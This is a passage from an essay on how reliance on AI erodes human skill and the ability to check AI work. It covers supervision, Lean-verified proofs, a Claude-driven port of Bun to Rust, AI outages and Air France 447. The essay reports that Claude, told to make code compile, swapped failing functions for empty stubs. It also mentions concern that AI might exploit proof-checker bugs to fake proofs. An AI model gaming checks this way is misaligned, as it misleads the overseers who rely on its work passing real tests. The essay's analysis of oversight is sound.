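However, this reply depends on the skill that people are losing. A FORTRAN user who had forgotten assembly could rely on Backus's team, who knew the compiler well enough to vouch for its output. AI developers can't vouch for a piece of code just because they know how they built the model. Someone has to test the code or read it, and reading it takes much the same skill as writing it. A person can safely forget assembly as long as a few compiler experts remain, but it is less clear how many people can safely forget how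 to read code.

### What if AI takes over the new skills too?

Earlier tools left people with something harder to do. Tube engineers moved on to transistors, and assembly programmers to designing larger programs. Dash expects programmers to write specifications, give agents the right background information and make sure the results pass their tests, but AI can already help with all of that.

Godbolt (2025), in *AI coding*, raises this problem by comparing programming with chip design. In the 1970s, engineers drew the 3,500 transistors of the 6502 processor by hand. Software later took over the drawing, and engineers went on to design chips with billions of transistors. Godbolt hopes AI will do the same for programmers, but notes that chip-design software mainly dealt with scale, whereas AI can also be creative. For example, while preparing a talk, Godbolt asked Claude to add an impressive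 feature to a program and suggested writing some tests. Claude proposed several features that would look better on stage, and Godbolt used one.

*Learning to code, 1990s vs 2026* puts the difference more strongly, arguing that earlier layers of abstraction hid mechanical work, such as managing memory, while AI hides the reasoning itself. Programmers need that reasoning when an abstraction "leaks", that is, when a problem in the layer below shows through and they have to understand that layer to fix it.

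The distinction between mechanical work and reasoning is less clear than it sounds. Managing memory seems mechanical now because machines do it, but in the 1950s it took ingenuity. The priesthood of programmers would have said that FORTRAN's designers were trying to automate reasoning, and they would have had a point. Programmers had previously worked out for themselves which values to keep in the 704's three index registers, the small, fast stores that a program uses to step through lists of data. Sheldon Best, who worked on the compiler, had to invent a method for it to make those decisions.

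The scope of the tool is a more solid difference. A compiler does one well-defined job, and its users always knew that the rest was up to them. AI has no such boundary, so a programmer who moves to higher-level work may find that AI can soon do that too. If AI eventually does everything reliably, including finding and fixing its own mistakes, programming skill will be obsolete, and programmers will have more reason to worry about their income than their abilities. Losing skill is most dangerous before that point, when AI does nearly all of the work but people still have to handle what it can't do. Compilers never created such a period, because no one expected them to design the program.

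### Will specialists keep the old skill?

The many assembly programmers could shrink to a few specialists because people knew where they would still need assembly. A games company could measure whether its program ran fast enough. Radar designers could work out whether to use a tube from the power and frequency they needed. Rhea reports that the frequency above which tubes were the natural choice had risen from 10 GHz to about 20 GHz by the late 1990s, but an engineer could look up the current figure at any given time.

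Nobody has a number like that for AI. The tasks it gets wrong can look just like the ones it gets right. Brookings describes an experiment in which consultants followed an AI's mistaken advice because they didn't know the subject well enough to spot the errors. If employers can't predict where AI will fail, they will find it hard to decide which specialists to keep.

One way around this is to choose which skills to keep by how serious a failure would be instead of how likely it is. A bank can keep people who understand its payment system because a mistake there would be serious, even if it doesn't know whether AI will make one. But specialists need enough work to stay in practice and to justify their pay. The American tube makers struggled with gaps between orders even though the Pentagon was a steady customer.

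### Could people rebuild it?

Programming is one of the easier skills to recover. The languages have manuals, plenty of code is available to study, anyone with a laptop can practise at no risk, and AI can teach it too. A company short of programmers in 2035 would be in a far better position than NNSA was with Fogbank.

Knowledge of a particular system is harder to get back. When a person writes a program, at least one person has understood it, even if they later leave. If an agent writes the program and nobody reads it, there may never have been anyone who understood it, and the company has to work out how it behaves for the first time, possibly while it is failing. AI can help explain the code, perhaps better than a former employee who has half forgotten it. But if an agent has just failed to fix the problem, its explanation may contain the same misunderstanding.

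The New Atlantis engineer's experience suggests which skills people may be able to lose without much harm. After more than ten years of coding, the engineer took a coding test and could have taught someone else the solution but could not write it in Java. If AI users lose only the ability to write out a solution they still understand, the comparison with assembly is a good one, and they could probably relearn the details quickly. The Boeing pilots had the opposite problem, probably because they had left the thinking to a computer, whereas the engineer had stopped writing code but was still designing systems. That may not last, because the engineer now also pastes colleagues' technical questions into an agent and sends back an edited version of its reply.

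## Whether people can check work they can no longer do

An engineer who edits an AI agent's answer before passing it on has become the agent's supervisor. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why that job is harder than it looks. She was writing mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, where computers had taken over much of the routine control.

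Designers of industrial plants automated what they could and left operators to watch the automation and take over when it failed. Both jobs require skills that people maintain by running the plant. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. Someone who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner again, and has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. They also know less about the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

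Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that operators may have to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because operators can't reliably tell which of the computer's decisions are wrong and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

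*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's experiments, and it may overstate the loss of physical skill. The Boeing pilots tested in 2014 could still fly by hand but had trouble working out what was wrong. Bainbridge also reported a concern that plants in 1983 were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that skill.

### The supervision argument

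Applied to AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI's work still needs human checking.
2. Checking the work takes the skill of doing it.
3. Relying on AI weakens that skill.
4. Relying on AI therefore weakens the checking.

This is the paradox of supervision that worried some of Anthropic's staff.

The simplest reason for people to check AI's work is that AI still makes mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by its models. Three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

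However, a human check can make the result worse, because people sometimes overrule an AI that was right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* draws on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments to argue that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's models, and their results varied widely, but they are still a good reason not to assume that adding a person makes work safer. Somebody still has to judge whether the result is what the user wanted, though, because even a faultless AI can carry out a badly worded request.

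### How checking compares with doing

People can check many things they couldn't make. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm that a finished one is right. Other work is about as hard to check as to do, and some is harder.

| Work | How someone could check it | Skill the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| A finished sudoku | Look for the digits 1 to 9 in all 27 rows, columns and boxes | Almost none |
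| A function that sorts a list | Run it on many lists and see whether each comes out in order with nothing missing | Thinking of awkward cases, such as an empty list |
| A fix for a known bug | Reproduce the fault, apply the fix and look for side effects | Knowing what else the change could affect |
| The design of a large system | Work out what happens with ten times the users, or when a part fails | Much the same as designing one |
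| The security of a program | Look for an attack its author did not foresee | Often more than writing the program took |

Much of the difference depends on what you can conclude when you look for a flaw and find none. One list in the wrong order proves that a sorting function is broken, and one successful attack proves that a program is insecure. But a reviewer who finds no way to attack a program may not have known where to look, and a reviewer with no skill will find nothing whether or not the program is secure.

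One senior engineer at Anthropic uses AI mainly when they already know what the answer should look like, an ability they credit to having learned programming "the hard way". This is good evidence that checking work near the bottom of the table takes the skill to do it. But people can often change a task to make it easier to check. For example, a manager who can't judge a design can ask for a prototype and overload it. Mathematicians have gone furthest in making their work easier to check.

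### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof, written with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are spread out. The proof has 17 million lines. Reading one line every two seconds for eight hours a day would take more than three years. Yet the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

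They had confirmed that the formal statement was right, that the code compiled, that it proved that exact statement, and that the proof was valid. Computers did nearly all of the last three checks, but people had to judge whether the statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. They had little to read because, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim, and the others only support it. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½.

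The formal statement also existed before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described the project that added the statement to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The same project proved an established theorem about prime numbers, which a badly wrong definition would probably have prevented.

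A statement can contain mistakes that Lean doesn't detect. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, meant to state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it. It is more dangerous to accidentally write a statement that is easier than the real theorem, because an AI could then give a valid proof of something nobody cares about.

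A mathematician who knows Lean can spot Buzzard's error without being able to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but such errors are harder to spot when the statement is long. The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

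People can also misunderstand what a computer has checked. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

The Riemann proof shows that checking work doesn't always require the skill to do it. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, but they checked a proof in a day because they had an exact statement of the goal and a machine that could test every step. They still needed people who understood the zeta function well enough to recognise the right statement.

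### A port that nobody could read in full

Software rarely has a goal as exact as the Riemann hypothesis. Porting a program, or translating it from one programming language to another, comes closer than most software work because the new version should behave like the old one. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the AI that did the port.

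The old program had 535,496 lines. Sumner used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to replace it in 11 days with a version that added just over a million lines. At two seconds a line, reading the added lines would have taken 70 eight-hour days. Sumner read a lot of the new code next to the old, but mostly checked the process that produced it.

Before the port began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, read the resulting guide, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, under instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner checked whether these reviewers were catching real discrepancies. The old program's tests, which contain about a million checks, could also run on the new one because they were written in a third language. Sumner confirmed that they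 were running and that none had been skipped.

Like the plant operators of 1983, Sumner was supervising work he had learned to do himself, and his experience helped. He had written the first version of Bun by hand in about a year, and he chose to translate everything at once because he had once ported part of another program by hand. When he asked Claude to make the code compile, it replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but did less. Someone who knew only that the errors were gone might have thought the code was fixed.

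A supervisor can learn a lot from reading a sample, provided they can recognise a fault. If 1% of changes are faulty and the supervisor reads 300 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty change is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If they recognise only half of the faults they see, the chance of finding one falls to 78%. But if only one change in 100,000 contains a disastrous flaw, the sample will almost certainly not include one.

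Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things that stopped working), all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, programmers use assertions to check that something is true. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but the kind of Rust assertion Claude used is removed from the released program, along with the code inside it. In one place that code included a step the program needed, so it worked in testing builds and failed in the released one. A reader comparing the two versions line by line could easily miss this unless they knew both languages well.

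Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the tests. If they failed to catch so many bugs in the old code, they could also miss bugs in a million new lines. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, but the question is a good one, since by Sumner's own count the new version fixes 128 bugs that were still in the old one.

A port need not be free of bugs, because its users are no worse off if the new program has the same faults as the old. But tests that missed old faults can also miss new ones, and the regressions show that some got through. The evidence from use is more reassuring. Anthropic had put the new version into its coding tool by June 2026, and Willison (2026), a programmer who examined the tool, concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. A company building something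 new would have no old version to compare it with and no ready-made tests, so its supervisors would have to rely more on their own judgement.

### Whether relying on AI weakens checking

Studies of earlier tools give the best reason to doubt that reliance weakens skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which students who used calculators got better at calculating and solving problems. It adds that students with calculators still had to work out what to calculate, which AI can also do for them. The experiments with beginners suggest that relying on AI does weaken skill, at least when people let it do their thinking, and the evidence on experienced workers is mixed.

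Supervising AI can also give people practice at checking its work. A programmer who reads AI-written code every day may write less code but read more. In the Trio experiment, the gap between people with and without AI was smallest for reading code and largest for debugging. If daily review keeps people good at reviewing, relying on AI could weaken their ability to do the work without much weakening their ability to check it. That depends on whether they actually review the work. As AI gets more reliable, reviewers find fewer faults, so they get less feedback on whether they would recognise one and have more reason to become complacent.

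*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* is one of the few studies to ask about solving and checking separately. It surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96% of participants. For problems they classed as difficult, these shares were confident that they could solve the problem themselves or check an answer:

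| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could solve it alone | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Could check an answer | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |

The three surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The fall in confidence about solving problems would fit a change from 18 people out of 20 to 16 out of 22, which could easily be due to chance. Different people took part each time, and the share of students rose from 43% in the first survey to 61% in the last. Students may have been less sure of themselves than the other respondents. There was no comparison group without AI.

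People who become less sure that they can check an answer haven't necessarily lost skill, because they may have learned how convincing a wrong answer can look. On the hardest of four test problems, which asked for the most profitable plan within certain limits, 93.8% believed the answer was correct and 47.8% got it right. The gap may not measure overconfidence accurately, because the researchers asked only people who had used ChatGPT what they believed, while the accuracy figure appears to cover everyone. Elsewhere the paper gives the gap as 34.6 percentage points instead of 46. The study is a reason to test people's checking directly by giving them answers with known errors, as the researchers also recommend.

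### AI as the checker

People who struggle to check an AI's work can ask another AI to check it. In the Bun port, this caught faults that most people would have missed. One piece of code passed memory to another part of the program to close later, then released the memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but it could have crashed the program. One of Claude's reviewers saw the problem and supplied a fix.

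How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses 10% of faults, both will miss 10 in every 1,000, but if they have the same blind spots, both will miss 100. Two copies of one model probably fall in between. A supervisor can estimate the overlap by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch, but has to know what realistic faults look like.

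Mathematicians faced a similar question about Lean itself. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that during 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false result, assuming standard set theory is sound. It was one of several independent programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

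AI helped with those checks too. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran them using Claude Code, Anthropic's Claude-based coding tool, and Alpöge had also written the proof with Claude. Nobody had to trust Claude's opinion of its own work, because Claude ran other people's checking programs, which either accept or reject a proof. Anyone with a large enough computer could run them again, and dozens of people reported compiling the code themselves.

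When an AI reviews a system design, nobody can confirm its opinion by running a program. That opinion may well be better than a human reviewer's, and a company could reasonably prefer it because of the AI's track record. But someone has to keep that record by finding out later which designs failed and why. Someone also has to tell the AI what the company cares about, such as whether a slow system is worse than one that occasionally loses an order. These jobs still take some skill, though less than designing the system.

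### If AI outgrows its supervisors

Poor checking can come from lost skill, as in the supervision argument, but people who have lost none can also fall behind. The mathematicians who certified the Riemann proof still knew how to read proofs. They used computers because no person could have checked 17 million lines. Even an operator in perfect practice can't do Bainbridge's impossible task if the computer's decisions depend on more factors than anyone can weigh in time. When AI's work is beyond every expert, more practice won't let people check it the way they used to.

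Preserved skill would still help people decide what to ask for and recognise whether they had got it, as the experts did with the formal statement. It would also let them give up less to keep AI's work understandable. Bainbridge pointed out that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even when better methods exist. A company could similarly tell its agents to use only designs that its engineers understand. The less the engineers know, the more good designs this rule excludes, and at some point the company would probably drop it.

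People may want to understand a result as well as be assured that it is correct. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He would not claim to know that OpenAI's results are true without studying them. That standard is too strict for someone who only needs a correct answer, since most people already rely on experts for most of what they believe, but it is about right for someone who wants to use the ideas behind the answer. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof, they were still looking forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas. AI can help explain them, but a reader needs to know enough mathematics to tell a real explanation from one that only sounds convincing.

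## How much skill to keep in case the tool fails

Mathematicians could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without being able to write it, but when an AI tool is unavailable, people have to do its work themselves or leave it undone. How much skill they need depends mostly on how soon the work must be done and how long the tool will be unavailable.

### Four ways to lose a tool

| What happens | Warning | Useful reserve |
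|---|---|---|
| The tool goes down for a few hours | None, but most work can wait | People who can do the few tasks that can't wait |
| The tool meets a case it can't handle | Sometimes only seconds | People in practice at working out what is wrong |
| The supplier retires the tool for good | Usually weeks or months | Manuals, old records and someone who can teach |
| A supplier or government cuts off access | Possibly none | Another tool, or enough people to keep essential work going |

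Most AI outages are short. Outage.Report's tracking page *Is ChatGPT down?* listed 22 incidents in the 12 months to 3 September 2026. They averaged about an hour and totalled 22 hours 29 minutes, or 0.26% of the year. If outages were spread evenly around the clock, someone who works 40 hours a week would lose about five working hours a year.

On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called outages common but three at once unusual. The failures also affected programmers who use the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Grok was down the longest, for 3 hours 37 minutes.

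The most detailed account of how people cope without AI is *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, in which Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to give up AI for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put some tasks off and dropped others. They also searched the web, which now felt laborious, and asked other people for help, which some had avoided for fear of being a burden. One stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Another adjusted their schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took much longer.

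Putting work off makes sense if the tool will be back in a few days, so doing so doesn't show that anyone had lost a skill. But the study probably missed the people who would have struggled most. One student said they would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because they had never done one without ChatGPT.

A government can cut off access to an AI tool. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 after the country's data-protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated that Italian programmers' output halved for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that bypass internet restrictions. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no significant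 overall effect on output in the first few days. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, France and Portugal for longer, and found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%.

Even the larger estimates are weak evidence of how much skill people lose, because ChatGPT was only about four months old when the ban began and programmers had hardly had time to forget how to work without it. They could also still use GitHub Copilot and Claude. A ban on every AI tool today would remove much more help, and the people affected would have less recent practice at working without it. A supplier could do the same to a single customer by closing its account.

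When an organization plans a tool's withdrawal, people have more time to prepare, but the time helps only if they know what the tool has been doing. The accounting firm chose when to withdraw its program and was still unprepared.

### Air France 447

Pilots may have only seconds to act when automation reaches its limits. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air-accident investigation agency BEA, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became wrong, and the autopilot disconnected.

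The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. Within a minute it was stalling, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it, and they never recognised the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not recognise it either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

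When the investigators simulated the flight without the co-pilot's control movements, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left but its altitude changed little. The blocked probes therefore did not force it into the climb, and better flying would probably have prevented the crash.

It is less clear that the co-pilots had lost a skill. They had never trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude, or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, so they had not acquired those skills in the first place. They may well have forgotten some of what they had learned about stall recovery, because pilots learn its principles in their first few hours of training and may then come close to a stall only a few times in their careers. But nobody had measured how well the co-pilots could once recover from a stall.

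The cockpit displays and warnings also made the problem harder to understand. The crew received no message that the speed readings disagreed. The guidance bars on the displays disappeared and came back, at times directing the pilots to raise the nose. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so lowering the nose, which was the right response, could set it off again. The captain had also left without clearly saying which co-pilot was in charge. Air France had started replacing this type of probe, and had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash.

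BEA compared the accident with 13 other flights on which airspeed readings had failed at cruising altitude. The autopilot disconnected every time, and BEA found no sign that any crew had followed the official procedure, yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Ordinary flying skill was usually enough, even when pilots didn't fully understand the fault. But several crews had doubted the stall warning, and BEA concluded that other pilots might also fail to react to it.

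Better flying, better probes or a clearer warning might each have prevented the crash, so you can't give lost skill a percentage of the blame. The evidence best supports the narrower conclusion that these co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude. Autopilots normally fly the cruise, so pilots learn to do this only if their airline arranges it.

In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal overturned a 2023 acquittal and convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Airways reports that the court listed inadequate pilot training and icing of the probes among the known risks that should have been dealt with sooner.

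### When practice pays

An organisation can decide whether to maintain a skill by comparing the cost of practice with the loss it would prevent. Practice pays when:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance of needing the skill in a given year, or the expected number of times if the need can arise more than once. L is the loss that practice would prevent each time the skill is needed, and C is the yearly cost of practice. For example, if a failure costs £1 million with practised staff and £1.2 million without them, L is £200,000.

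All the numbers in these two examples are invented:

| | Bank's payment system | Marketing team's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A fault the AI can't find | A short AI outage |
| Expected times a year (p) | 0.1 | 10 |
| Loss prevented each time (L) | £600,000 | £300 |
| Expected yearly saving (p × L) | £60,000 | £3,000 |
| Yearly cost of practice (C) | £15,000 | £27,600 |
| Does practice pay? | Yes | No |

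In the bank's case, practice cuts the repair time from 16 hours to four, and each hour costs £50,000. Six engineers practise for five days a year, at £500 a day each. The marketing team's 20 people each write reports without AI for an hour a week, 46 weeks a year, at £30 an hour. This practice saves each of them half an hour during an outage.

Nobody knows exactly how often an AI agent will fail to find a fault, but the bank only needs to know whether the yearly chance is above 2.5%. Above that level, practice saves more than it costs on average, because £15,000 is 2.5% of £600,000.

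The rule uses averages, so it suits losses that an organisation can absorb. If a single failure could bankrupt a company or kill an airline's passengers, the organisation has reason to spend more than the rule implies. Practice may also help people check the AI's work when the tool is running normally, and an organisation should count that benefit.

### Skills that can wait

People don't need to keep a skill ready if they can relearn it before the work becomes urgent. Suppose an AI system runs a company's payroll once a month, and the staff could relearn the job in a week. They could still pay everyone on time if the system disappeared the day after payday, but wages would be about six days late if it disappeared the day before. Practice can prevent only the loss from that delay, so L may be quite small.

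The co-pilots on Air France 447 had less than a minute to respond, so they could use only skills they already had. A hospital that loses an AI system for planning staff rotas may have days, and a company whose supplier gives three months' notice has longer.

Only people who once had a skill can relearn it faster than a beginner would learn it. If everyone who ever ran the payroll by hand has left, the company has to allow for the full time it takes to learn the job. The staff will also need manuals, old records and preferably a teacher, which cost much less to keep than a practised team. The company could check its estimate by asking one person to relearn the job every year or two and timing them.

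### Ways to keep a skill in practice

Rules on recent experience are the simplest to enforce. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. But such a rule helps preserve only the skills it requires pilots to practise. A pilot could make hundreds of landings without ever hand-flying at cruising altitude, and the co-pilots on Air France 447 had met their training requirements. BEA therefore recommended that European regulators require regular exercises in recognising a stall and recovering from it by hand, including at high altitude.

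The US regulator has also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on suitable flights. Hand-flying may be the wrong skill to concentrate on, since the Boeing pilots tested in 2014 were better at it than at working out what was wrong.

Organisations can also ignore their own rules about keeping skills. The US Coast Guard required crews on its largest classes of ship to stay proficient in celestial navigation, finding a position from the sun and stars. But according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, most sextants, the instruments used for this, got "more attention from annual property inventories than from watch officers".

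KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that the US Navy ended all celestial navigation training in the fleet in 2006 because GPS and computers had made it seem unnecessary. The Navy later became worried about cyber attacks, and an instructor said of the electronic systems, "There's no backup." It resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011 and at the Naval Academy in 2015, and planned to extend it to enlisted sailors.

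By then, few of the Navy's future officers had any experience of it. Michigan Public (2016) reported that when a Naval Academy instructor asked a class of about 20 in early 2016 who had ever worked out their position from the stars, one student half-heartedly raised a hand and another wavered. The Navy could still restart the training because the skill had survived elsewhere, for instance among yachtsmen, who were still buying sextants as a backup.

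A reserve skill can be useful even if it is much less precise than the tool it replaces. A skilled navigator can fix a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). That is far less precise than GPS and not enough to enter a narrow harbour, but it is enough to cross an ocean. It is unclear whether the new training produced many skilled navigators. The Naval Institute article calls the Academy's teaching a three-hour introduction. The U.S. Navy says that nearly 600 students a year also encountered the subject on summer cruises, but gives no results from tests at sea.

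In 2011 the Navy chose to rely on designated specialists, limiting the training to navigators and their assistants. This costs less than training everyone, and the few who train get more practice, but a specialist has to be able to arrive in time. A ship in mid-ocean can usually wait for its navigator to come on deck, but when the captain of Air France 447 got back to the cockpit, the aircraft was already stalling.

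Regular work without AI has better evidence behind it, because Tatel found that even occasional practice slows the loss of accuracy. But Tatel studied physical tasks, and nobody has tested how many AI-free days a programmer needs. The South Koreans who gave up AI for four days said they understood their work better, but Oh and colleagues didn't test their understanding.

Days without AI may reduce some learning as well as some output. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian programmers took up new programming languages 8.4% less during the ChatGPT ban, though using a new language is not the same as being able to write it unaided. An occasional day without AI could still be worthwhile as a test, because it would show a manager which tasks nobody can do unaided any more.

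Simulation lets people practise rare failures safely. But the BEA found that pilots training for unreliable airspeed knew the scenario in advance, so it didn't surprise them. It also found that simulators couldn't reproduce the real variety of warnings. Similar training did not seem to help the Boeing pilots either. Software companies can make their exercises more realistic by planting an unannounced fault in a copy of the real system and asking engineers to find it without AI. They should change the fault each time, or the engineers will learn the answer instead of how to look for it.

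### A second AI as the reserve

A company may not need people in reserve if it can switch to another AI. An analyst quoted in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* recommends using several models, along with other fallback plans. For a short outage, switching models is often much cheaper than keeping staff in practice, and the second model can also do work that no employee ever learned.

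How well a second AI tool works as a backup depends on whether both tools fail at the same time. If ChatGPT and Claude were each down for 0.26% of the year, at unrelated times, both would be down at once for about three and a half minutes a year (0.0026 × 0.0026 × 8,760 hours). But on 3 September 2026, their problems overlapped for about an hour and a half, based on the times ITPro gives, though not every user lost both.

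It is uncertain why the outages overlapped, and CircleID reports that nobody has demonstrated a shared cause. SpaceX, which owns xAI and rents computing capacity to Anthropic, reported a failure at its Memphis data centre and apologised to other companies that use its computers. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Some users suggested that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. If so, the backup failed because too many people needed it at once. Two AI services can also depend on the same network company. In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world.

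A company can avoid many of these problems by running an open model on its own computers. That would also protect it if a supplier closed its account. When Italy banned a single service, programmers still had other options. But a law against all such tools, or a power cut in the company's building, would still leave it without AI.

A second AI model is a less useful backup when the first has failed because the problem is hard. If an agent can't find a fault because the system's logs are wrong, a different agent will read the same logs. Similarly, Air France 447 had three sources of airspeed information, and ice affected all of them at almost the same time.

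Bad data can mislead people too, as it did nearly all the Boeing pilots when their airspeed readings failed. Engineers are a useful second opinion only if they have practised questioning the readings and know another way to check them. So the bank in the example above has reason to pay for its five days of practice even if it has a second AI, provided the engineers spend some of that time on faults that both models missed.

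## Where the next experts come from

The bank's six engineers will eventually retire, however well they keep in practice, and their replacements will have to come from today's juniors. AI could cut off that supply without weakening anyone's existing skill if it leads employers to stop hiring beginners.

### The training bargain

In many occupations, juniors do routine tasks for less than the work is worth, and experienced colleagues train them in return. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. Those fees cover the associate's salary and the cost of the training.

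The bargain solves a problem that another economist, Gary Becker, identified. If a firm pays to teach someone skills that any employer can use, a rival may hire that person as soon as they are trained. If juniors do enough useful work to cover their wages while they learn, the firm loses less when they leave.

Suppose a junior does work worth £65,000 a year and costs the firm £60,000 (£40,000 in wages and £20,000 in senior colleagues' time). The firm gains £5,000 a year. If AI starts doing half of that work for almost nothing, the junior contributes only £32,500 and the firm loses £27,500 a year, or £110,000 over four years of training.

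The firm might accept that loss if the trained worker later brought in £160,000 more than they cost. But if half of its trainees leave when they qualify, it can expect only £80,000 back from each, so it would do better to hire people whom other firms have trained. If every firm does the same, there will be no trained people to hire. Training would still have gained the industry £50,000 per trainee, because those who leave are just as useful to their new employers.

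Brookings calls this a coordination failure. It adds that a firm can't replace all the expertise it loses by hiring, because senior staff also know how the firm deals with its own clients and problems. That part of the problem should be easier to solve. Knowledge of one firm is worth little to its rivals, so the firm has less reason to fear that they will poach the people it teaches.

Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed six senior software engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates. A start-up founder who had let many juniors go said there had been "no impact whatsoever". Asked what a junior could do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription, the founder replied, "I don't think there's anything." But the founder also called the question of who will become the next senior a serious, unsolved problem. An engineer at a large company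 said that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, but now also used AI. Yu and Moon suspect that formal training programmes protect juniors at such companies, though six seniors are too few to test that.

### How long a shortage takes to appear

A hypothetical industry has 1,000 experts. Each year 40 retire, and 40 juniors qualify after ten years of training. Today, its employers halve the number of juniors they take on.

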